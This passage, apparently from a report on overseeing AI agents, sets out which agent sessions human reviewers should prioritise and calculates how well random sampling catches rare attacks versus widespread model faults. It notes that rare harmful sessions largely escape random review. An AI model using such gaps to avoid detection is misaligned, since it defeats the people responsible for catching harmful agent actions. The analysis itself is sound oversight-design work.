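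This leaves people with a manageable number of cases: paused agents, large payments awaiting approval, agents whose access has grown, and new or changed definitions. They should also read some sessions chosen at random, including ones that no detector has flagged. Reading 100 sessions a day at five minutes each would take one person a little over eight hours.

Reading randomly chosen sessions is almost useless against rare attacks. If reviewers found nothing wrong in 3,000 sessions over a month, as many as one session in 1,000 could still be harmful, which is 100 a day at this company. But random reading works well against the shared faults that anomaly detection tends to miss. If a new model mishandled 5% of all sessions, no agent would stand out from the others, but a day's sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one faulty session, though the reviewer would still have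 to recognize the fault.
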